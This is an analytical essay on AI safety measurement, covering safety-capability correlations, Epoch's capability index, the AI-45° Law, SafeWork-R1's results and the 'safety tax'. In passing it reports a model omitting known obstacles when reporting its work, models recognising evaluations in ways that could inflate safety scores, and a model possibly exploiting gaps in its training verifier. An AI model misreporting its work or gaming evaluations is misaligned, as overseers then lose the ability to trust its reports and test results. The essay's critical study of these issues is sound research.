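Researchers disagree about which benchmarks measure safety and which measure capability. Ren and colleagues count GPQA as a safety benchmark, while the 2026 audit uses it for half of its capability score. Ren and colleagues also classify Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, as a test of alignment, and found that it had a correlation of 0.62 with capability. *PropensityBench* uses the site's ratings to measure capability, which makes the near-zero correlation it reports between capability and safety a little harder to interpret. Still, in that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of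 the highest ratings and was among the most likely to take harmful actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet was less likely to do so than most models rated above it.

A low correlation with capability isn't enough to show that a benchmark measures safety. Random numbers would have a low correlation too, and Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't guarantee quality. Better evidence would be two different safety tests that still agree after the effect of capability is removed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* checks for this by ranking models on two safety tests and on capability, subtracting from each safety rank the part that capability rank predicts, and correlating what remains. For AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and a separate jailbreak test, the correlation was 0.72 across 19 models.

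This is the best evidence in either study that some safety benchmarks measure something real besides capability. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97 when the audit allows for the small number of developers. Both tests also measure compliance with harmful requests and use OpenAI models as graders. AgentHarm had a correlation of only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks after the same adjustment. The common property seems to be resistance to harmful requests, which is much narrower than safety in general. It also depends on who made the model. After the audit adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in ranks on the blackmail test and more than half on the jailbreak test.

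Safety tests of recent commercial models may also measure the companies' filters rather than the models. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark based on government rules, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores because filters in the companies' systems blocked the harmful prompts before they reached the models. The filters are useful safeguards, but a correlation between capability and these scores would partly reflect which companies run strict filters.

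The newest models scored higher than their predecessors on capability tests, but their safety results are mixed. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that jailbreak resistance had worsened and adjusted the model's refusals in response. Anthropic's claims are more favourable. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a coding benchmark, up from its predecessor's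 56.3%, and Anthropic says the model did as well as its other recent models or better on most alignment measures.

Two releases can't establish a correlation, and in both cases the company reported on its own product. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If this ability grows with capability, it could raise a safety score without making the model safer. Neither the 2024 method nor the 2026 audit would distinguish this from a real improvement.

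### A current capability scale

Ren and colleagues' capability scores are of little use for today's models. GPT-4o already scored 100% on one of their twelve benchmarks and more than 90% on three others, which leaves stronger models little room to score higher. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score too close to full marks to be told apart.

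Epoch's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks of different difficulty, 41 of them in Epoch AI's overview. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score. In a standard form, the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how steep the curve is. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with an ECI of 140 would be expected to score 50%, a model at 150 would score 88%, and a model at 160 would score 98%. The second ten-point step is worth as much as the first on the index but adds only 10 percentage points on the benchmark instead of 38. A harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 160, would still separate the two stronger models easily, at 12% and 50%.

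Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together. Many models have results on several benchmarks, and Epoch uses these overlaps to estimate which benchmarks are harder. It can therefore place two models on the same scale even if they share no benchmarks. A standard principal component analysis, by contrast, needs a result for every model on every benchmark. Epoch only scores models with results on at least four benchmarks.

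The index has an arbitrary scale with no maximum, on which Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index began, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. The strongest model's latest score is 174, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data. GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023. Epoch puts the pace of improvement at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

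Small differences on the index mean little. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, with a 90% confidence interval of 145.3 to 148.5, and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so it is uncertain which model ranks higher. Epoch also warns that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that makers of open models do this more aggressively. New results can change scores, even for old models. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes by the GitHub user hugobowne, describes Anthropic's internal version of the index, which includes hundreds of mostly private benchmarks and produces scores that are not directly comparable to Epoch's.

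The ECI is still a clear improvement for the safetywashing test, because developers of a new safety benchmark could look up the ECI scores of the models they tested and report the correlation with their own results in an afternoon, without running a dozen capability benchmarks themselves.

Safety is harder to put on such a scale. Epoch describes single-domain versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but the cybersecurity version is closer to a measure of dangerous capability than of safety. *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024), which ranks models on both safety and capability, summarises its detailed safety results with a plain average across tasks. About a third of those tasks had average scores above 0.9, so many of them do little to distinguish the models, and the plain average doesn't adjust for their difficulty.

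Researchers could apply Epoch's method to safety benchmarks, but it works best when the benchmarks rank models in broadly the same order. Capability benchmarks do, with an average correlation of about 0.68 in Ren and colleagues' study. The safety benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?* had a median correlation of 0.22. That paper also compared its results with random data to look for a common factor and found none that stood out, though with only 18 models it could have missed one. For now, an index of resistance to harmful requests looks more realistic than an index of safety as a whole, because resistance is the area where two separate tests have agreed.

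## The AI-45° Law and its diagonal

In the 2022 proposal and the safetywashing test, capability is mainly something researchers have to control for. Yang, Lu, Wang and Zhou treat it as a goal alongside safety. In their December 2024 position paper, they propose that the two should ideally improve at the same rate. Equal rates appear as a 45° line on the capability-safety plane, so they call the principle the AI-45° Law. The law is a rule that they think developers ought to follow, and their main complaint is that AI development doesn't follow it.

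The law differs from the 2022 proposal on what an ideal improvement looks like. Hendrycks and Mazeika preferred model B, which gained safety and no capability. A developer who kept producing models like B would move straight up the chart, further from the 45° line, which is a fault under the law if it continues for long.

### Yellow lines and red lines

The law permits a band around the diagonal because progress is uneven. A company might release a stronger model in spring and finish its new safeguards in autumn. Yang and colleagues worry most about the lower right of the chart, where capability exceeds safety, and they mark two boundaries there. The yellow line is an early warning, and models that cross it need more rigorous testing and assurance. The red line is further from the diagonal and marks existential risk.

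Yang and colleagues call the present state of the field "crippled AI" because safety lags behind capability. Some summaries instead apply the term to models so restricted that they are hardly useful. That reading doesn't fit the paper, which introduces the yellow and red lines as divisions within crippled AI and places both on the side of the chart where safety is too low.

*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later position paper from the same laboratory, defines red lines, which must never be crossed, as irreversible, catastrophic risks. It cites the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. A 2024 statement from those meetings lists things no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

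A line on a chart of two averages cannot easily represent a list of forbidden acts. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides safety into 94 risk dimensions. Suppose a model scores 90 on all of them, then drops to 0 on the one that covers help with biological weapons. Its unweighted average falls from 90 to about 89. The model has crossed a red line in the scientists' sense, but its point on the chart has hardly moved.

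### Three layers and five levels

The position paper also proposes a plan for reaching the line, called the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system that matches people at most intellectual work). It draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal reasoning on three rungs. The lowest rung is noticing that two things go together, such as that people who take a drug tend to recover. The second is predicting what will happen if a doctor gives the drug to a new patient. The third is asking whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

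Yang and colleagues' ladder has three corresponding layers:

1. At the approximate alignment layer, developers train a model to behave in ways that people approve of. Sun and colleagues give supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and RLHF as typical methods, and they call the result static and "correlation-based".
2. At the intervenable layer, people can check what a system is doing and step in. They might monitor its outputs, halt it, or find and alter the internal circuits behind an unsafe behaviour.
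3. At the reflectable layer, the system examines its own reasoning, considers what would happen if it acted differently, and corrects itself.

The paper separately defines five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. At the lowest level, for example, doctors can trust a hospital system to read a scan correctly. They might then trust the diagnosis it infers, the treatment it recommends, its unsupervised actions, and finally its work with staff and other AI systems.

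The ladder's layers and levels partly define what "safer" means, but they only give an order, and a slope can't be calculated without measured amounts. Nobody can calculate whether a step from trustworthy reasoning to trustworthy decision-making matches a ten-point rise in capability. The ladder is therefore more useful as a way to organize safety research than as a scale for the vertical axis.

### From a line to coevolution

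*R²AI* elaborates that temporary deviations from the line are tolerable, but that staying below it for long increases the risk of catastrophic misalignment, while rising above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation". AI45 Lab, a platform that Shanghai AI Laboratory set up for safety work, takes the same position on its introductory page and places the current balance below 45°.

Sun and colleagues sort existing safety work into two approaches. "Make AI Safe" covers what developers do to a finished model, such as fine-tuning, adversarial testing and filters. Sun and colleagues consider these methods brittle and reactive. "Make Safe AI" means designing a system to be safe from the start, for instance with mathematical guarantees, but they think current versions struggle with unforeseen dangers. They propose safe-by-coevolution, a form of the second approach modeled on the immune system. Just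 as a body builds immunity through repeated exposure to pathogens, an AI system would become safer through repeated attacks, both simulated and real.

The argument has the form of a proof by induction. Developers first verify that a system is within a defined safety margin. They then design the upgrade process so that any system within the margin stays within it after an upgrade. If both conditions hold, the system remains safe no matter how many upgrades follow.

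The second condition is difficult to meet because it has to hold after every upgrade. If each upgrade has an independent 99% chance of keeping the system within its margin, the system has only about a 61% chance of staying within it through 50 upgrades. Sun and colleagues accept that some risks will exceed the safeguards, so they add a reset. When a system shows red-line behaviour, developers halt it, redefine the margin and rebuild from a version they can verify. The reset is sensible if the failure is recoverable, but they warn that a single catastrophic failure could be irreversible.

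R²AI, short for "resistant and resilient AI", is the proposed design. Resistance means withstanding known threats, and resilience means recovering from unforeseen ones. A fast model responds in real time while a slower one checks and reasons. A "safety wind tunnel" simulates attacks, and an external environment supplies realistic situations. Over time, the fast model would absorb what the slow one has learned, which should reduce the resources needed for safety.

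Sun and colleagues also extend the Causal Ladder to five levels of safety, which differ from the five levels of trustworthiness. The first two are alignment and intervention. The other three are successive levels of reflection: a system that imitates safe reasoning, one whose safety mechanisms adapt through experience, and one that can prove its guarantees mathematically.

The view that capability is worth pursuing also affects the design. Sun and colleagues cite a hypothesis that AI is most dangerous when it combines intelligence, the ability to take consequential actions, and goals of its own. One response is to build tools without such goals. Sun and colleagues reject that approach and want systems to form safe goals under continual supervision, because they expect these goals to make behaviour more consistent across situations. A developer who followed Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter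 advice would have reason not to build such systems, since forming goals is an advance in capability.

The induction argument requires a system to stay within a safety margin, not to follow a 45° line. Staying within that margin may take an increase in safety that is larger or smaller than the gain in capability. The margin is more useful than the line because developers could define it for a particular hazard.

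Shanghai AI Laboratory has continued to use the law in training its model SafeWork-R1 and in its framework for managing severe risks. Applying the law to machines that act in the physical world would require different safety tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph dated 19 October by the laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, covers skills such as protecting a robot's balance and recovering from a fall, which tests of a chatbot's refusals don't measure.

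### On the line or parallel to it

The AI-45° Law can mean either that safety should rise as fast as capability or that a model's safety score should equal its capability score. Yang and colleagues' principle of equal improvement is the first rule, which concerns rates, but descriptions of dips below the line rely on the second, which concerns position.

A model can move at 45° and still be below the diagonal. Suppose a developer raises capability from 80% to 90% and safety from 50% to 60%. Both scores gain ten percentage points, so the model moves at exactly 45°, but its safety score stays 30 points below the diagonal. That gap will never close if both scores keep rising at equal rates. To reach the diagonal at 90% capability, the model would have needed a safety gain of 40 points, a path of about 76°.

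Heron, the invented model from earlier, has the opposite problem. Its capability score rose from 40 to 60 and its safety score from 60 to 70, so it stayed above the diagonal, but its path climbed at only about 27°. Another upgrade of the same size would put it on the diagonal at 80 and 80, and one more would put it below, at 100 and 90. The rates of change therefore show the problem while Heron is still above the diagonal.

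If safety currently lags behind capability, as Yang and colleagues believe, it has to improve faster than capability until it catches up. The advice to improve both at the same rate applies only after that.

### How the angle depends on the units

Even the 45° path in the example depends on the units, because a percentage point can represent different amounts of improvement. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, while going from 50% to 51% reduces it by only 2%.

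Log-odds are one way to allow for this. The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4, and one that succeeds 90% of the time has odds of 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

In the example, the odds for capability rise from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25, and the odds for safety rise from 1 to 1.5, a factor of 1.5. The slope is ln 1.5 / ln 2.25, which is exactly 0.5 because 2.25 is the square of 1.5. This corresponds to an angle of about 27°. Measured in log-odds, safety improved half as much as capability, even though both rose by the same number of percentage points.

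Log-odds are a reasonable choice, and in fact the curve behind Epoch AI's capability index implies them. On that curve, the log-odds of a model's expected score rise in a straight line with its capability. Other choices are reasonable too, and they give other angles for the same upgrade:

| Unit | Rise in capability | Rise in safety | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 10 | 45° |
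| Log-odds | 0.81 | 0.41 | 27° |
| Nines of reliability | 0.30 | 0.10 | 18° |
| Standard deviations | 0.5 | 2 | 76° |

The last row assumes that, across the models tested, the standard deviation is 20 points for capability scores and 5 for safety scores. Safety then appears to improve much more than capability, because a ten-point gain is large relative to the spread of safety scores. Both scores rise in all four rows, so a developer can claim that both improved regardless of the units, but they rise equally in only one row.

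On some pairs of scales, a path can't follow the 45° line for long. The frontier score on Epoch's index, which has no maximum, has been rising by about 14 points a year. A safety score of 60% that rose at the same rate would reach 100% in less than three years, and after that the path could only flatten, however good the safety work was.

It is possible to choose units that give the 45° line a real meaning. Suppose a model complies with a share 1 − *p* of harmful requests, and each time it does so it causes an average harm *H*. The expected harm per harmful request is *H* × (1 − *p*). In base-10 logarithms, this becomes

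log₁₀(expected harm) = log₁₀ *H* − *k*

where *k* is the number of nines in the refusal rate. Now put log₁₀ *H* on the horizontal axis and *k* on the vertical. Expected harm stays constant exactly when both rise by the same amount, so every 45° line on this chart is a line of constant expected harm. The diagonal is one of these lines, and a yellow or red line could run parallel to it, at a level of harm that people had agreed not to exceed.

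I find no better case for the number 45 than this one, but it changes the law considerably.

The horizontal axis has to show dangerous capability, while Yang and colleagues' chart shows capability in general. Nobody can measure *H* with much accuracy. A model above the diagonal on this chart does less harm. The only reason to object to it would be the drawbacks of the extra safety, which neither axis shows.

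### A chart of leading models

Sun and colleagues also plot real models, and report that GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and other leading models score much higher on capability than on safety. They take this as evidence that current safety methods can't keep up. The data come from AIBench, an evaluation site that *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) lists with the subtitle "Towards trustworthy evaluation under the 45° law". In the chart's caption and footnote, Sun and colleagues don't name the benchmarks behind either score or explain how AIBench scaled the scores.

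Those details decide where the models appear. A hard mathematics test and an easy refusal test would put nearly every model above the diagonal, and an easy mathematics test and a hard jailbreak test would put them below it. Two sets of safety results for models from 2025 show how large the effect can be. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) give these average scores, here as percentages:

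| Model | HELM Safety | HELM AIR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87 | 48 |
| Grok-4 | 84 | 40 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that all six models had a capability score of 80. With HELM Safety on the vertical axis, all six would be above the diagonal, and a reader might conclude that the industry was overdoing safety. With HELM AIR, four would be below it, and Grok-4 would be 40 points short. The two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, apart from a tie, but the choice between them changes which models count as safe enough for their capability, which is what the diagonal is supposed to show.

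Models can be compared without knowing whether they are above or below the 45° diagonal. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general capability benchmarks at its release but trailed other leading models on safety. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind on capability and came first on safety. This is good evidence that a developer can get much better safety scores at nearly the same capability.

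Whether safety is falling behind over time is a separate question, which requires running the same tests on successive models. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, are more cautious than Sun and colleagues. They consider it unclear whether gains in capability have brought matching gains in safety, partly because evaluation is so fragmented. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, likewise finds that the field has no "shared measurement language". Safety may well be lagging, but a chart with unexplained axes is weak evidence for that.

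### A guiding principle or a measurement

Yang and colleagues call the law a guiding principle, and their chart is a diagram of an ideal, so the natural defence is that the law was never meant as a measurement. On this reading, developers should put serious effort into safety whenever they put serious effort into capability, and should treat a long period of neglecting safety as a warning. Arguments about logarithms don't affect that advice, and a laboratory can follow it without computing an angle.

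This is a fair defence of the 2024 paper but a poor one of the chart in *R²AI*, because Sun and colleagues use the distance between real scores as evidence of an imbalance. They therefore need to show that the two scales are comparable, even if the law is called a principle.

The upper half of the law also needs evidence beyond the principle itself. Too much safety could slow useful work, for instance if a model refused harmless requests. But in HELM Safety results for six models, scores on XSTest, which checks for this kind of over-refusal, ranged only from 95% to 99%, while scores on HarmBench, which measures resistance to harmful requests, ranged from 40% to 98%. GPT-5 had the highest HarmBench score and still got 97% on XSTest. These results give no sign that safety made the safest models less useful, but the sample is small and refusing harmless requests is only one way safety could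 reduce usefulness.

A developer could also appear to satisfy the law by choosing a convenient safety benchmark. If it plotted TruthfulQA scores, which closely track capability, on the vertical axis, its larger models would sit further towards the upper right without any safety work.

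## SafeWork-R1, a model trained to improve on both axes

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published an attempt to apply its AI-45° Law, the principle that capability and safety should rise together. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes how the lab trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba for text and images, with a programme called SafeLadder. The resulting model reasons at length before it answers. The lab reports average improvements of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general benchmarks.

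*SafeWork-R1* (Wang, 2025), a summary by one of the project's leads, argues that safety and capability don't have to trade off if the base model is strong and the training is well designed. Other researchers have found that safety training makes reasoning models noticeably worse at reasoning. The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, mostly because they start from different baselines.

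### Three verifiers and four stages

SafeLadder relies mainly on reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that score well. A simple rule can score a maths answer, but scoring safety takes judgement, so the lab trained three other models, called verifiers, to help.

The safety verifier learned from responses that human annotators had sorted into six categories. Three of these were safe: a refusal, an answer with a warning, and an answer that carried no risk. Another category was unnecessary refusals. The lab also added 20,000 harmless queries so that the verifier would not simply favour caution. The value verifier rates replies as good or bad, based on 80,000 examples from more than 70 kinds of moral situation. To be rated good, a reply to a malicious prompt also has to steer the conversation in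 a constructive direction. The knowledge verifier penalises correct answers that the model gave with low confidence, because rewarding lucky guesses would teach the model to guess.

The training has four stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates long worked examples of reasoning, many of them taken from stronger models.
2. In M³-RL, the lab first trains general capability alone, then trains capability, safety and values together. It chose this order because models tended to forget their safety training when they went on to harder tasks.
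3. In safe-and-efficient RL, the lab sorts the model's answers to general questions by length and gives the shorter half a small bonus. Reasoning models often write harmful material in their chain of thought before giving a safe answer, so the lab wanted less of it.
4. In deliberative search RL, the model learns to look things up online and to state how confident it is.

The fourth stage balances accuracy with reliability, meaning that the model's confidence should match whether it is right. Training gives reliability more weight when it falls below a target of 0.9 and less when it rises above it. Across four search benchmarks, accuracy rose from 26% to 43% and confident wrong answers fell from 43% of the total to 8%. Both are large improvements, although average reliability reached only 0.75.

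### Results against the base model

These are the main scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Respond safely to harmful requests that use images | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | Notice when a picture makes a request unsafe | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| SIUO | Notice when harmless text and a harmless image are dangerous together | 38.2 | 90.5 |
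| XSTest-Safe | Answer harmless requests that sound dangerous | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| FLAMES | Uphold human values under hostile prompts in Chinese | 39.1 | 65.3 |
| Five general benchmarks, average | Solve problems in science, maths and other subjects | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| IF-Eval | Follow precise instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 |

The headline averages are relative gains, not percentage points. SIUO rose by 52.3 points, or 137% of its starting score, and no other safety benchmark rose by as much as 46 points, so an average gain of 46.54 points is impossible. The average gain on the first four benchmarks in the table was 25.8 points. Relative gains also give most weight to the benchmarks on which the base model did worst. The average relative gain across the lab's six safety and value benchmarks is about 48%, close to the headline figure, but it falls to about 30% without SIUO.

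The average score on the five general capability benchmarks rose by 7.7 points, or 12.6% of the starting average. Half of that gain came from Olympiad, a set of competition problems.

The score on IF-Eval, one of the seven general benchmarks behind the 13.45%, fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The lab describes this as "no significant drop", but the share of failures nearly doubled, from 13.7% to 25.1%. On the value side, the sixth benchmark, M³oralBench, tests moral judgement about images. SafeWork-R1 improved on two of its three parts but fell from 75.7% to 70.9% on the third, which covers how the model responds.

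SafeWork-R1 improved its safety scores while refusing fewer harmless requests. It answered 99.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 91.2%, compared with 96.8% for Claude Opus 4. The scoring was lenient, since the lab counted any safe response short of a full refusal as a success, so a partial refusal could pass. The lab also includes XSTest in its safety average, so a small part of the reported safety gain is a gain in usefulness.

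Among the commercial models in the comparison, GPT-4.1 came closest to SafeWork-R1 on the four safety benchmarks, averaging 84.1% to SafeWork-R1's 89.2%. It also scored lower on the general benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored much higher than SafeWork-R1 on the general benchmarks (84.2% against 68.9%) but lower on safety (81.6%), so neither of these two models beats the other on both axes.

The lab applied versions of SafeLadder to three more models, and the model card for *SafeWork-R1* lists all four under a permissive licence, so outsiders can test them. Two of the three took the same safety and general benchmarks as the main model:

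| Base model | Safety, before and after | General capability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.4 → 89.2 | 61.2 → 68.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 67.0 → 87.3 | 60.9 → 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.4 → 84.1 | 44.1 → 52.2 |

The pattern is similar in all three rows, so the main result is unlikely to be a fluke of one base model. In the smallest model, though, most of the capability gain came from one benchmark of Chinese school exams, where the score rose by 25 points. The model's score on graduate-level science questions didn't change.

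### The slope of the improvement

The lab also charts the model's safety and capability scores during training. Each point is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through. According to the lab, safety and capability improved together and achieved "a striking 45° balance rate".

The final scores don't support this when both axes use the same scale. Safety rose 25.8 points and capability rose 7.7, which makes a path of about 73°, and the two headline percentages make one of about 74°. Adding IF-Eval to the five general benchmarks steepens the path to 80°. A chart can still show a 74° path at 45° if a point of capability takes up about three and a half times as much space as a point of safety.

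The law implies a steep path for a model that starts out with too little safety. Whether Qwen2.5-VL-72B did depends on the benchmarks. Its average on the two value benchmarks was 49.9%, well below its capability score of 61.2%, and training closed most of that gap, to 64.9% against 68.9%. On the four safety benchmarks, however, the base model was already two points above the diagonal, and SafeWork-R1 finished 20 points above it. The warning in *R²AI* about rising above the line hardly applies here, because the model also became more capable. SafeWork-R1 improved on both axes, which is worthwhile, but it improved more on safety than on capability.

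### Who chose and judged the tests

The developer chose the benchmarks and ran the tests, which is normal for a model report but leaves room for favourable choices. The developer also uses "safety" to cover value alignment, trustworthiness and "other relevant concerns". A gain on FLAMES counts towards the same total as a gain in resisting harmful requests, even though a model could improve on one and not the other. The developer also chose the risk categories in the safety verifier's training data partly to match evaluation benchmarks, which probably made the scores rise faster than safety on unfamiliar problems.

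In the jailbreak tests, SafeWork-R1 gave harmless responses to 90.2% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 60.6% for the base model and 81.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lab scored the responses with its own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training, so SafeWork-R1 may have learned what the verifier overlooks. The lab reported that when its staff read some of the conversations, they found that SafeWork-R1 occasionally gave harmful content that the verifier did not score as very harmful. The comparison with Claude is hard to interpret because only SafeWork-R1 had trained with that verifier.

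The lab also claims that SafeWork-R1 has an intrinsic "safety mindset". As evidence, it compared the internal activity of a smaller version with safe reference answers and found that the match jumped at words such as "remember" and "avoid". These jumps could equally reflect reasoning about safety or a habit of adding warnings. Under the verifier's labels, an answer with a warning counts as safe, and the staff who read the conversations noticed that the model tended to include more warnings.

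In a separate study, 243 people talked with SafeWork-R1 and four other models, and the lab found its model comparable to the leading ones. The topics came from SIUO and M³oralBench, so the study is only a weak test of whether the gains extend beyond the benchmarks.

### The safety tax

Researchers have long suspected that making a model safer makes it less capable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this loss, called the "alignment tax," to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. The loss is more often called a "safety tax" when it comes from training on safety data, especially in reasoning models.

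*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax by comparing a model's reasoning performance before and after safety training. In simplified notation:

safety tax = max(0, *R*<sub>before</sub> − *R*<sub>after</sub>)

If reasoning stays the same or improves, the tax is zero. The survey instead defines the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows from safety fine-tuning. That wording is unhelpful because experiments, not the definition, should determine whether a loss occurs.

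In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on an ordinary Qwen model, on 1,000 safety examples with no reasoning examples mixed in. They trained one version on DirectRefusal, where a short, fixed thought and a refusal follow each harmful question, and another on SafeChain, which has long chains of thought. They tested each version on competition maths, a broader set of maths problems and graduate-level science questions, and counted how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

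| Version | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers but lowered the average reasoning score by 7.1 points. One of the three tests has only 30 questions, so a difference of three questions accounts for nearly half of that drop. The table also shows that reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers.

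Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this sequence of training, but their results for two other models fit that conclusion less well. With SafeChain, a DeepSeek model lost only one point on the science questions, and its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The training made LIMO32B worse at reasoning without making it safer, so its result isn't a trade-off.

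Safety training may also make a model less willing to answer harmless requests, which reasoning tests don't measure. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) raises this concern about two safety-trained versions of a small DeepSeek reasoning model. One was trained with the SafePATH method, and the other with the 1,000 safety examples that Wang, Tu and colleagues compiled for reasoning models in *STAR-1*. Both versions responded safely to every openly harmful request. But when they had to piece together the harmful aim from fragments, 18% of the SafePATH version's responses and 45% of the STAR-1 version's were unsafe.

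### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Huang and colleagues measured the safety tax against the model just before safety training, when it could already reason well. Shanghai AI Laboratory compared SafeWork-R1 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had not yet been through SafeLadder's reasoning training. The larger gain from the capability data therefore hides any capability lost to the safety data.

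Applying the lab's comparison to Huang and colleagues' own table makes the difference plain. Measured from the ordinary Qwen model, the SafeChain version improved its reasoning from 40.8% to 56.3%, a relative gain of 38%. Its 7.1-point safety tax has disappeared from view. (It would still fail as an example of joint improvement, because its harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 30.8%.)

To measure the tax in SafeWork-R1, the lab would need a second copy of the model with the same capability training but no safety or value data. If that copy scored 75% on the general benchmarks, the 68.9% score would mean a tax of about six points, even though SafeWork-R1 beat the original model. The fall on IF-Eval could reflect such a tax, or the long reasoning examples may have caused it.

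The lab's version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is better evidence, because that model could already reason at length when SafeLadder training began. Its rate of harmful responses fell from 21.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 62.0% to 0.2% on StrongReject, which both test harmful requests. It lost 1.0 point on graduate-level science and 1.4 on one maths test, but gained between 7 and 9 points on a harder maths test, a coding test and a broad test of general ability. It also answered 98.0% of XSTest's harmless requests. These results show that a developer can make a reasoning model much safer without the losses that Huang and colleagues saw. They don't prove that the safety data itself caused no loss of capability, because the lab trained general capability alongside safety here too.

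Safety data seems to do less damage when it resembles what the model would have written anyway. Huang and colleagues suggested this as the reason for the DeepSeek model's one-point loss, since a closely related model had written the SafeChain examples. Later methods use a similar idea. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* proposes refining safety data to fit the kind of text the model already tends to produce. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples, with some steering towards refusal, and reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning.

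This may also be why reinforcement learning does comparatively well. In supervised fine-tuning, a model copies text that someone else wrote, whereas in reinforcement learning it mostly practises on its own answers. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards improved reasoning without reducing safety. By contrast, s1.1-32B learned to reason by copying worked examples, and its harmful answers rose sharply. SafeLadder's later stages use reinforcement learning, as does *SAVeR²*, which selects training problems of moderate difficulty and rewards the model on several measures at once.

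The length of the reasoning is a less convincing explanation. DirectRefusal's short, fixed thoughts may well have taught the model to stop thinking, including about maths. But SafeLadder also favours shorter reasoning, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study in which shorter traces improved the trade-off. The problem with DirectRefusal may instead be that it used the same thought in every example.

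The evidence suggests that the size of the safety tax depends on the training method, and that good methods can make it small. It may not reach zero. According to the 2025 survey, even the methods that reduced the tax left a slight loss in general performance.

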